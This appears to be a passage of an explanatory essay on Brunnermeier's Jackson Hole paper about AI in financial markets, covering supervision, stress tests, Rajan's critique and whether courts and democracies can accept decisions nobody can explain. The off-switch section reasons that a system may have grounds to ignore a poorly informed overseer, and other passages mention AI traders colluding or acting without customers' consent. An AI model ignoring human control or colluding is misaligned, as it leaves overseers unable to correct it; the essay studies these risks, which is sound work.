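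Refusing more often would not help. Suppose 95 of the program's 100 trade requests are sound and she refuses ten at random. On average, she blocks 9.5 sound trades and 0.5 unsound ones. To do better, she needs information that helps her tell sound trades from unsound ones.

Her approval is still useful if the bank asks her something she can answer. She may not be able to judge whether selling is wise, but she can check whether the bank could survive being wrong about $2 billion, or whether the request breaks a limit. The prospect of liability may also lead her to demand better tests before the bank installs the program, when there is time to run them.

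### Supervisors a generation ahead

Brunnermeier's most ambitious proposal is that nobody should release an AI model, or a financial product based on one, until the supervisor has a more capable model. Otherwise, he argues, supervisors will always understand less than those they inspect.

As written, the rule would let financial supervisors delay models that have nothing to do with finance. Supervisors also have little influence over foreign companies. Brunnermeier notes that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the best Western models in mid-2026 at a fraction of the cost. Anyone can download it, so an American supervisor could not have kept it from the public by refusing permission. And a better general model might still lose to a trading firm's older model trained on the firm's private data.

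Even if a supervisor had the best model in the world, its staff would have to decide whether to believe it. Brunnermeier considers using a panel of AI validators, but warns that a hundred near-copies of one model would be little better than a single validator. A more varied panel would make fewer shared mistakes, but someone would still have to check it, so the supervisor would face part of the same problem with its own models that it faces with those used by traders.

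### Vetting private AI and leaving its goals unfinished

Supervisors could instead vet the AI that private firms use. Brunnermeier would base this on how they approve the internal models banks use to calculate capital. That precedent is discouraging, because German banks' approved models underestimated defaults. Supervisors could compare those estimates with the defaults that followed, but a trading agent need not produce any figure they can check this way. Brunnermeier accepts that approval would lapse with every update. He wants adversarial testing before release, monitoring afterwards and a power to recall the AI, like the one used for the painkiller Vioxx.

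He also suggests designing AI systems to treat their objectives as incomplete, so that they have to learn what people want from people's behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, explains why such a system might accept human control. Suppose a trade has a 60 percent chance of gaining society $10 million and a 40 percent chance of losing society $10 million. If the system makes the trade without asking anyone, the average gain is $2 million. If it first asks a person who can tell whether the trade is good, she allows it only when it is, and the average gain is $6 million.

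That calculation assumes the person understands the trade. If she judges correctly with probability *q*, asking her is worth (10*q* − 4) million dollars, which exceeds $2 million only when *q* is above 60 percent. Under asymmetric understanding, she may be right only half the time. A system designed to pursue only what people want would then have reason to ignore her, so the proposal is weakest in the scenario it is meant for.

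### Planning for the loss of an AI model

A stress test for AI failure would be much easier to carry out, because it requires no theory of what AI understands. Central banks would assume that a widely used model breaks down, falls into an attacker's hands or suddenly becomes unavailable. They would then check whether banks and exchanges could switch to a rival or an older version and keep their essential services running. Brunnermeier's slides cite the withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 as an example of dependence on a model.

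It should also cover people's skills. Brunnermeier compares AI with satellite navigation, which has made paper maps hard to buy and left people worse at finding their way. Cash is a closer parallel, because its depots and delivery routes disappear as people stop using it. When a blackout stopped card payments in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, only cash worked. A bank may keep an older risk model as a backup, but it also needs staff who remember how to use it. The simplest way to find out whether they do is to have them work without AI for a day.

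People's dependence on AI agents can grow without anyone choosing it. As more agents trade, markets become more complicated, so people hand over more decisions to agents. Meanwhile, AI companies improve their models by learning from how customers use them, which attracts more use. Brunnermeier hopes that people's understanding will suffer at first and then catch up as they build new institutions. If the gap in understanding grows too fast, they may lose the ability to regulate AI. He does not estimate how near that point is, and lists finding a way to measure the gap as a task for future research.

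His second stress scenario is financial. In early 2026, fear that AI agents would replace ordinary business software cut the value of software companies by about a fifth within weeks. A bank that had lent heavily to such companies could lose money because of AI even if it didn't use AI itself.

### Do the proposals fit together?

Separate venues, tests for AI failure and limits on borrowing all reduce the damage from a mistake, and they support one another. For example, an official who knows that firms can trade without AI will be more willing to switch it off.

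Other proposals are alternatives to one another. Brunnermeier recommends vetting private AI as an option only for those who want to avoid blunt rules "at any price". The call for more capable official models is also hard to reconcile with his view that traders would keep their advantage even if the central bank had AI. He also suggests that central banks could bypass the markets, for example by steering credit directly. But this would enlarge the central bank's balance sheet, and he warns that the balance sheet is what brings it into conflict with traders.

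Brunnermeier's proposals contradict each other most clearly on variety. He wants regulators to require different kinds of trading software so that programs are less likely to collude or fail together. But he also wants AI models to become interchangeable, to prevent dependence on a few companies, and wants regulators to discourage companies from making their models distinctive. Rajan, who discussed the paper at Jackson Hole, objected that this would spread ownership while making the models' reasoning more alike. Having ten suppliers of almost the same model would protect a bank if one supplier went bankrupt, but not if all the models made the same mistake.

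### Rajan's replies

Rajan also questioned whether the contest will be between humans and AI, since he expects people with AI on both sides. Brunnermeier could reply that the two sides would still differ, because a central bank publishes its reasoning and traders do not. But the central bank can demand records that traders never see, so the market may not always have the advantage.

People are opaque and misaligned too, as Rajan pointed out. Brunnermeier's paper mentions Nick Leeson, whose hidden trades brought down Barings Bank in 1995. Brunnermeier thinks people are easier to govern because they fear dismissal, prison and disgrace, and because other people can interpret their motives. These checks failed at Barings, but they give a regulator more to work with than a program's description of itself.

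The financial system already has safeguards against people whose thinking can't be observed. Rajan lists supervision and making decision-makers risk their own money as remedies for misaligned goals. He also points to capital, collateral and borrowing limits, which would have stopped the ten funds from building their trap. These protections are weaker against a danger that doesn't show up in past prices, because lenders often base margins (deposits against possible losses) on recent price swings and ask for little when markets have been calm.

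Rajan thinks the greatest danger may be that AI traders all do the same thing, like the programs that sold into the crash of 1987. To see how likely this is, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly. The three versions differed a good deal in wording. He took this, along with simulations by Anand and colleagues, as a sign that varied models coordinate less. But the lamb still followed Mary in all three versions. Likewise, traders will still cause a crash if they all sell, even if they give different reasons.

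The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky described less comforting simulations at the Atlanta Fed's conference. In one, the market became synchronized and moved from crisis to crisis when AI traders that watched the whole market and adapted to it made up only about 6 percent of trading, or even less. Kedrosky called his work purely experimental, and the threshold presumably depends on how he built the traders.

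Another of Kedrosky's experiments bears on Rajan's suggestion that AI might stay calm and buy when people panic. He gave language models seven thinly disguised episodes from the past century, including the Great Depression. They tended to underestimate the severity of the real crises and overestimate that of minor trouble. Buying during a panic helps if the panic is groundless, but a bank whose program kept buying through the early stages of the Depression would have been ruined.

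Rajan also mentioned research that may make AI easier to explain and to align. If that research succeeds, Brunnermeier's scenario does not arise, because he defines it as one in which people cannot adequately interpret the machine's decisions.

### How central bankers responded

The paper did not dominate the conference. Capurro, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote mostly about inflation and interest rates in *Key takeaways from the Fed’s annual Jackson Hole conference*. They thought the research papers showed central banks struggling to keep up with technology, but their example was digital tokens that represent financial assets. The summary by the New York Fed's research director, Liberty Street Economics' *Jackson Hole* (2026), concentrates on payments and does not mention Brunnermeier.

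Boston Fed president Susan Collins told Reuters reporter Ann Saphir that papers that "frame stark alternatives" can help start a serious conversation. Saphir found that Collins and other central bankers were more concerned with near-term effects of AI. Several of Brunnermeier's remedies would also be unwelcome to Warsh, who prefers a smaller balance sheet and less intervention in credit markets.

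Fed governor Michael Barr has discussed some of the same dangers in more practical terms. In February 2025 he warned that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation, according to InvestmentNews. He returned to the subject in a speech in Milan on November 16, 2026, published as Barr (2026), *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his concern that a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and that customers' agents might spot signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits before anyone could respond.

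The Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞, in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), also reports that about 87 percent of respondents in the Fed's *Financial Stability Report* named AI as a major risk. This figure measures how worried respondents are, and they may have had very different dangers in mind, such as a fall in AI share prices. Barr wants banks to verify a customer's consent to each specific action and to put technical limits on what agents can do.

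Barr said that traders do not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading. Large banks have already found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts with no verifiable proof that the customers had authorised them, which is a simpler problem than the one Brunnermeier describes.

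## Whether a public authority may act on a decision it cannot explain

An official who makes a decision she cannot explain may be breaking the law, because courts in Europe and the United States can demand a public authority's reasons. Courts usually don't ask this of central banks. The main exception is a German ruling of May 5, 2020, on the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. The case did not involve AI, but the judges wanted the kind of explanation that people often cannot get from a neural network.

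### What the German judges found missing

In March 2015, the ECB began buying government bonds on a large scale because inflation was too low. By November 2019, it and the euro area's national central banks had bought about €2.1 trillion of them. Several Germans complained to their country's Federal Constitutional Court that the ECB had exceeded its mandate. The case is named after one of them, the businessman Heinrich Weiss.

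EU law lets the ECB run monetary policy but leaves most economic policy to national governments. It also requires proportionality, meaning that a measure's side effects must not outweigh its purpose. Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020) reports that the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled 7 to 1 against the ECB's bond purchases in their existing form, because the ECB had never shown that it had weighed the side effects. The court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) lists several, including cheaper borrowing for governments, stronger balance sheets for banks, losses for savers and the survival of companies that would otherwise have failed. In its decisions, the ECB had said only that inflation was still below target and that no milder measure was available.

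The judges held that they could not tell whether the purchases did more harm than good, because the ECB had not documented that it weighed the harms against the benefits. Even an excellent decision would have failed this test if nobody had recorded the reasons for it.

The EU's Court of Justice had approved the purchases in December 2018, after asking only whether the ECB had made a "manifest" error. The German judges objected that such a lenient test would let the ECB gradually extend its powers. They called the EU court's review not *nachvollziehbar*, meaning that another person could not retrace its reasoning. They therefore refused to follow the court's judgment on this point, though they accepted its finding that the purchases were not illegal financing of governments.

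German judges cannot give orders to the ECB, so they ordered the German government and parliament to press it for a proper assessment. They also ruled that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part in the purchases after three months unless the ECB adopted a new decision with comprehensible reasons.

### How the dispute ended

The same day, the ECB (2020) replied that it took note of the ruling and remained committed to its mandate. Three days later the Court of Justice insisted that it alone could decide whether an EU institution had broken EU law, and the president of the European Commission soon backed the court, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*.

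The practical problem was resolved within two months. In June the ECB's Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of the purchases at an ordinary meeting and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. On July 2 parliament voted by a large majority that the ECB had met the judges' requirement, and the Bundesbank went on buying bonds. In 2021 the Constitutional Court declined to order anything more. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany that June and dropped them in December, after the German government had promised to respect the primacy of EU law, but neither court conceded that the other has the last word.

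The ECB could settle the matter quickly because its economists had studied the side effects for years and had papers to hand over.

### What the ECB could have filed if a model had decided

Suppose a neural network had chosen the amount of bonds to buy by minimising a loss function. The score might be 100 times the square of the gap between forecast inflation and a 2 percent target, plus the cost to savers in billions of euros. The ECB could then have filed this:

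| | Buy €60 billion a month | Buy €30 billion a month |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast inflation in two years | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Forecast cost to savers | €40 billion | €25 billion |
| Score | 9 + 40 = 49 | 36 + 25 = 61 |

This is better in one respect than what the ECB wrote in 2015, because it includes a side effect, a forecast of it and the weight it was given. A judge could see that halving the weight on inflation from 100 to 50 would make the smaller purchases the better choice, with a loss of 43 against 44.5. A loss function that left out savers would have proved the complainants' case.

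But the choice also depends on the forecast of 1.4 percent. If the smaller purchases would have led to inflation of 1.6 percent, they should have scored 41, and the model's choice was wrong. An economist who forecast 1.4 percent could explain how bond purchases make loans cheaper and how much more firms then invest, and critics could challenge each step. For an unexplainable model, the ECB could file only test results and a record of past forecasts, none of which covered purchases on this scale in the euro area. The judges could check how the model had weighed the effects of the purchases, but not whether it had forecast those effects correctly.

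The ECB could use a language model to write the missing explanation, but a plausible explanation may have nothing to do with how the network produced its number. The Governing Council could also adopt the network's proposal for its own reasons. That would be lawful if its members believed those reasons and had seriously considered the alternatives. If they would have accepted any number the network gave, their stated reasons would not be the real basis for the decision.

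### What European law requires

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state their reasons. The Court of Justice has held that the reasons must allow the people affected to understand the decision and a court to review it, but need not cover every point of fact and law. In its 2018 judgment, the court counted the ECB's press conferences and published accounts of its meetings as part of the explanation. On disputed economic questions, it asked only that the ECB use its expertise and technical means "with all care and accuracy". A central bank that had thoroughly tested an opaque model might therefore satisfy the EU court but not the German one.

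The ECB probably has less room to act without an explanation when its decision concerns a single bank. The law that made it a bank supervisor separately requires it to give reasons for its supervisory decisions, and the bank concerned has the money and the motive to sue. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the ECB's refusals to let six French banks leave certain savings deposits out of their leverage ratios, because the ECB had not looked closely enough at how those deposits worked. If a program that no one could explain had made the refusals, the ECB could not have shown that it had looked at the deposits at all.

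### How far American courts reach

The Administrative Procedure Act lets American courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion*, 2020). In the leading case, from 1983, the Supreme Court found that the government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars without properly considering whether to require airbags alone. An agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

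This standard hardly applies to interest rates. In 1929 a borrower named Raichle complained that the New York Fed had raised rates without economic justification. Judge Augustus Hand refused to examine the question and called the idea of correcting interest rates by court order "almost grotesque", since conditions in the money market could change from hour to hour. *Judging the Fed*, Ostrowski's 2021 study of such lawsuits, finds that the few precedents all treat rate decisions as unreviewable and that the Supreme Court has never taken up the question. It is also hard to find anyone who could sue. An appeals court suggested in 1978 that the FOMC's decisions affect nearly everyone, so nobody has the special injury a lawsuit requires.

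An American court would therefore probably not ask why Milton, Mallaby's name for his algorithmic Fed, had raised the policy rate. Judges do review the Fed's bank regulations much as they review other agencies' rules. But Ostrowski notes that supervisors often get banks to comply through informal pressure, which produces no final decision for a court to examine.

Congress also requires the Fed, through the Federal Reserve Act, to record the votes and the reasons for each FOMC decision on open-market policy and to include them in its annual report. If an opaque program set the rate, officials could truthfully record its inputs, goal and output, but little about why those inputs led to that output. Congress could treat that as a breach of the Act even if no court would.

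### The case for regulating by robot

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that machine learning can fit comfortably into existing American law. They consider whether agencies may delegate power to a machine, and whether using one would violate due process, the ban on discrimination or the duty to be transparent. On transparency, they say an agency should disclose what its algorithm optimises, how it does so and what data it uses. Analysts can explain this mathematically, even if the result makes no intuitive sense.

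Coglianese and Lehr expect judges to accept such explanations because judges already defer to agencies on complicated science. In another case from 1983, the Supreme Court let the nuclear regulator assume that long-term storage of radioactive waste would do no environmental harm. The Court said that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An appeals court reviewing a computer model in 1981 had insisted that responsibility remain "with the agency rather than the computer", and Coglianese and Lehr think disclosure can achieve this. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese 2021) goes further, suggesting that responsible automation might serve democratic accountability better than current practice does.

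Judges do not always defer to an agency that has experts and a model. They may rule against it because it has not justified a particular step. Coglianese and Lehr quote a trial judge who in 2011 declined to second-guess a fisheries agency's model of pesticides in salmon streams. An appeals court reversed that judgment in 2013 because the agency had not explained key assumptions, such as that young fish would be exposed to lethal concentrations for 96 continuous hours. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state lines, because the Environmental Protection Agency had not explained whether its limits would still make sense if some states dropped out.

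The most serious objection rests on a limitation that Coglianese and Lehr concede. Machine learning cannot tell an agency that X causes Y, and so cannot establish that regulating X would reduce Y. This matters little when a supervisor uses a program to decide which bank to inspect first, because the inspectors will find out whether the bank is in trouble, but it matters a great deal when the supervisor writes a rule. Suppose a supervisor learns from a program that banks paying unusually high interest on deposits often fail. High rates are then a good warning sign, but if the supervisor caps them, weak banks may lose their depositors and fail sooner. To defend the cap in court, the supervisor needs evidence that high rates cause failures, which accurate predictions do not provide.

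The argument in *Regulating by Robot* is strong for sorting cases but weak for making rules or setting interest rates, where the authority's action changes what it is predicting. Carefully designed experiments can sometimes provide evidence of what an action causes, but a central bank has few opportunities to run them.

An American agency that adopts a program's output first and writes a justification afterwards could also have that justification rejected in court. Courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, not by better ones its lawyers find later. And in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was not the real reason.

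Secrecy can be a problem even when a formula is understandable. Coglianese and Lehr note that agencies may lawfully withhold trade secrets and some data used in enforcement. But in 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston's teachers challenge performance scores that a private company had calculated with a secret formula. The school district could dismiss teachers over scores they had no way to check. The district later settled. A bank whose supervisor relied on a supplier's secret model might make a similar argument.

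### Firing a governor requires an explanation

American courts require more explanation for dismissing a Fed governor than for setting an interest rate. The latest rulings on the Fed's independence concern its officials rather than its policy decisions. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that before dismissing a governor, the president must explain the evidence against her, give her a way to respond and set a deadline. President Trump's social media post demanding that Lisa Cook resign did not meet these requirements.

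The justices did not decide whether the allegation that Cook committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed, which she denies, would be sufficient cause. The White House then set up a three-member committee to hear the case. On November 17 her lawyer said Cook would not attend its December hearing and called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

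The protection is also narrow, because the heads of most other independent regulators lost theirs in a companion ruling (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). A president who can dismiss the head of an agency can probably also get its program's goal changed, and outsiders may not notice if nobody can explain the program's decisions. The majority in *Cook* upheld the Fed's existing enforcement powers, but in a footnote it declined to approve any new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. If Congress put the Fed in charge of vetting traders' AI, the protection might not cover that job. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026).

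### Tucker's conditions for unelected power

A lawful arrangement can still lack legitimacy, meaning that citizens have no good reason to accept it. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give power to officials whom voters cannot remove. He wrote his conditions for institutions run by people, but they can also serve as a test for a program that sets the policy rate:

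| Tucker's condition | Would a rate-setting program meet it? |
|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal, and society's preferences about it are fairly stable | Partly: the program needs numbers that Congress has never supplied |
| Politicians could not credibly commit themselves to the policy | Yes, but delegation helps only if they cannot easily change the program |
| People can be confident that the tools work, and there are experts outside the institution | A readable formula can meet this, but an opaque program gives outside experts little to examine |
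| The institution does not make major choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values | Only if elected politicians choose the weights in the loss function |
| Legislators can oversee both the institution and the system as a whole | They can see the results, but may be unable to judge the decisions |
| The post brings enough public esteem to motivate those who hold it | Not the program, though perhaps its designers |

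The condition about outside experts is the hardest for an opaque program to meet. Legislators cannot assess a rate decision themselves, so they depend on economists outside the central bank to warn them when it is going wrong. Those economists can dispute a Taylor rule term by term, but they cannot examine an opaque program's reasoning in the same way.

Tucker thinks central bankers resist pressure for easy money partly because their reputation depends on keeping inflation low. A program has no reputation to lose. If nobody can alter it, it needs no motive to keep its promises, but TerraUSD showed how badly such a program can do when circumstances change. If people can alter the program, those people's motives matter, and it may be unclear whose reputation is at stake.

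Tucker also says that such institutions should publish the principles by which they use their discretion, and that the law should settle in advance what happens in an emergency. He prefers committees in which each member has a vote, so that no single person holds the power. A fixed formula is itself a published principle, and a simple one with weights chosen by the legislature would come close to meeting his conditions, whatever its economic faults. Nobody could write down the principles of an unexplainable network, and one network making every decision would concentrate power in much the way Tucker wants to avoid.

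### Responsibility for advice

Central banks so far use AI only to advise the people who decide. Mustacchi argues in her October 2026 article that even this use can weaken accountability. When an AI system supplies much of the evidence for a decision, she says, accountability has to begin with that evidence. Otherwise the Governing Council remains formally responsible while the real judgement is spread among a model, the team that runs it and the officials who read the result.

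She thinks the ECB should be able to reconstruct what a system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. She does not want the ECB to publish every model. For its inflation model, the record of one meeting might show a forecast of 2.6 percent, a named economist's note that the model seemed to overreact to gas prices, a reduction to 2.3 percent, and the name of the director who approved it.

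Such a record would take little work to keep, and it would address the lack of documents that the German judges complained about in 2020. Researchers could also use it years later to check whether the economists' corrections had improved the forecasts. But it would show only how people handled the 2.6 percent, not why the model produced it. If the economist cannot find out why, she can write only that she saw no reason to object. Staff may also learn to write notes that protect them from blame.

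Mustacchi is more convincing when she says that an algorithm cannot defend a decision in public. Central bankers are held accountable mostly by having to explain their decisions, and an official who can say only that the model recommended a rate rise cannot give that explanation.

### Would democracy end if nobody understood finance?

Harari told a BIS conference in May 2024 that perhaps 1 percent of people really understand the financial system, and asked what would happen if AI reduced the figure to zero. The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell 'the end of democracy'* (2024) quotes him as saying it would be "really the end of democracy", at least for democratic societies. He argued that much of politics is about money, and that voters cannot hold anyone accountable for decisions that nobody understands. His remedy was to build good institutions.

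One can reply that democracy has never required voters to understand finance. Harari himself guesses that 99 percent of them do not. They judge governments by results, as many did in 2024 after prices had risen sharply, and leave the details to experts. If that works when only 1 percent understand finance, it is not obvious why it would matter so much if nobody did.

However, results alone are a poor guide. Suppose a faulty program adds half a percentage point to inflation in an average year, while oil prices, wars and other events typically push it 1.5 points up or down. Voters would need about 36 years of figures to distinguish the fault from bad luck with the confidence researchers usually want. Voters also blame politicians for things no politician controls. *Democracy for Realists* (2016), by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, presents evidence that American voters have punished governing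 parties for droughts and floods.

Voters can judge a central bank on more than its results because some experts examine the reasoning behind its decisions. An economist working for the opposition can read the bank's forecast, find a doubtful assumption and point it out on television within a week. Voters do not need to follow her argument, as long as the bank's own economists can answer it and other experts can judge the answer. This is the collective understanding that Brunnermeier describes. It depends on a few experts, and Harari asks about a world without them. In that world, the opposition could still say that inflation is too high, but not what the bank should have done differently.

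Harari's conclusion still goes too far. A parliament can vote to remove a system it does not understand, provided the economy can run without it. Experts can also examine some opaque programs by experiment. An outside economist with a copy of a rate-setting program might find that it raises rates whenever gas prices jump, and publish the result. She would learn nothing about situations she did not think to try, but she would have a specific finding to raise with the central bank. This is a good reason for a legislature to require that outsiders can run such a program before it gets any power.
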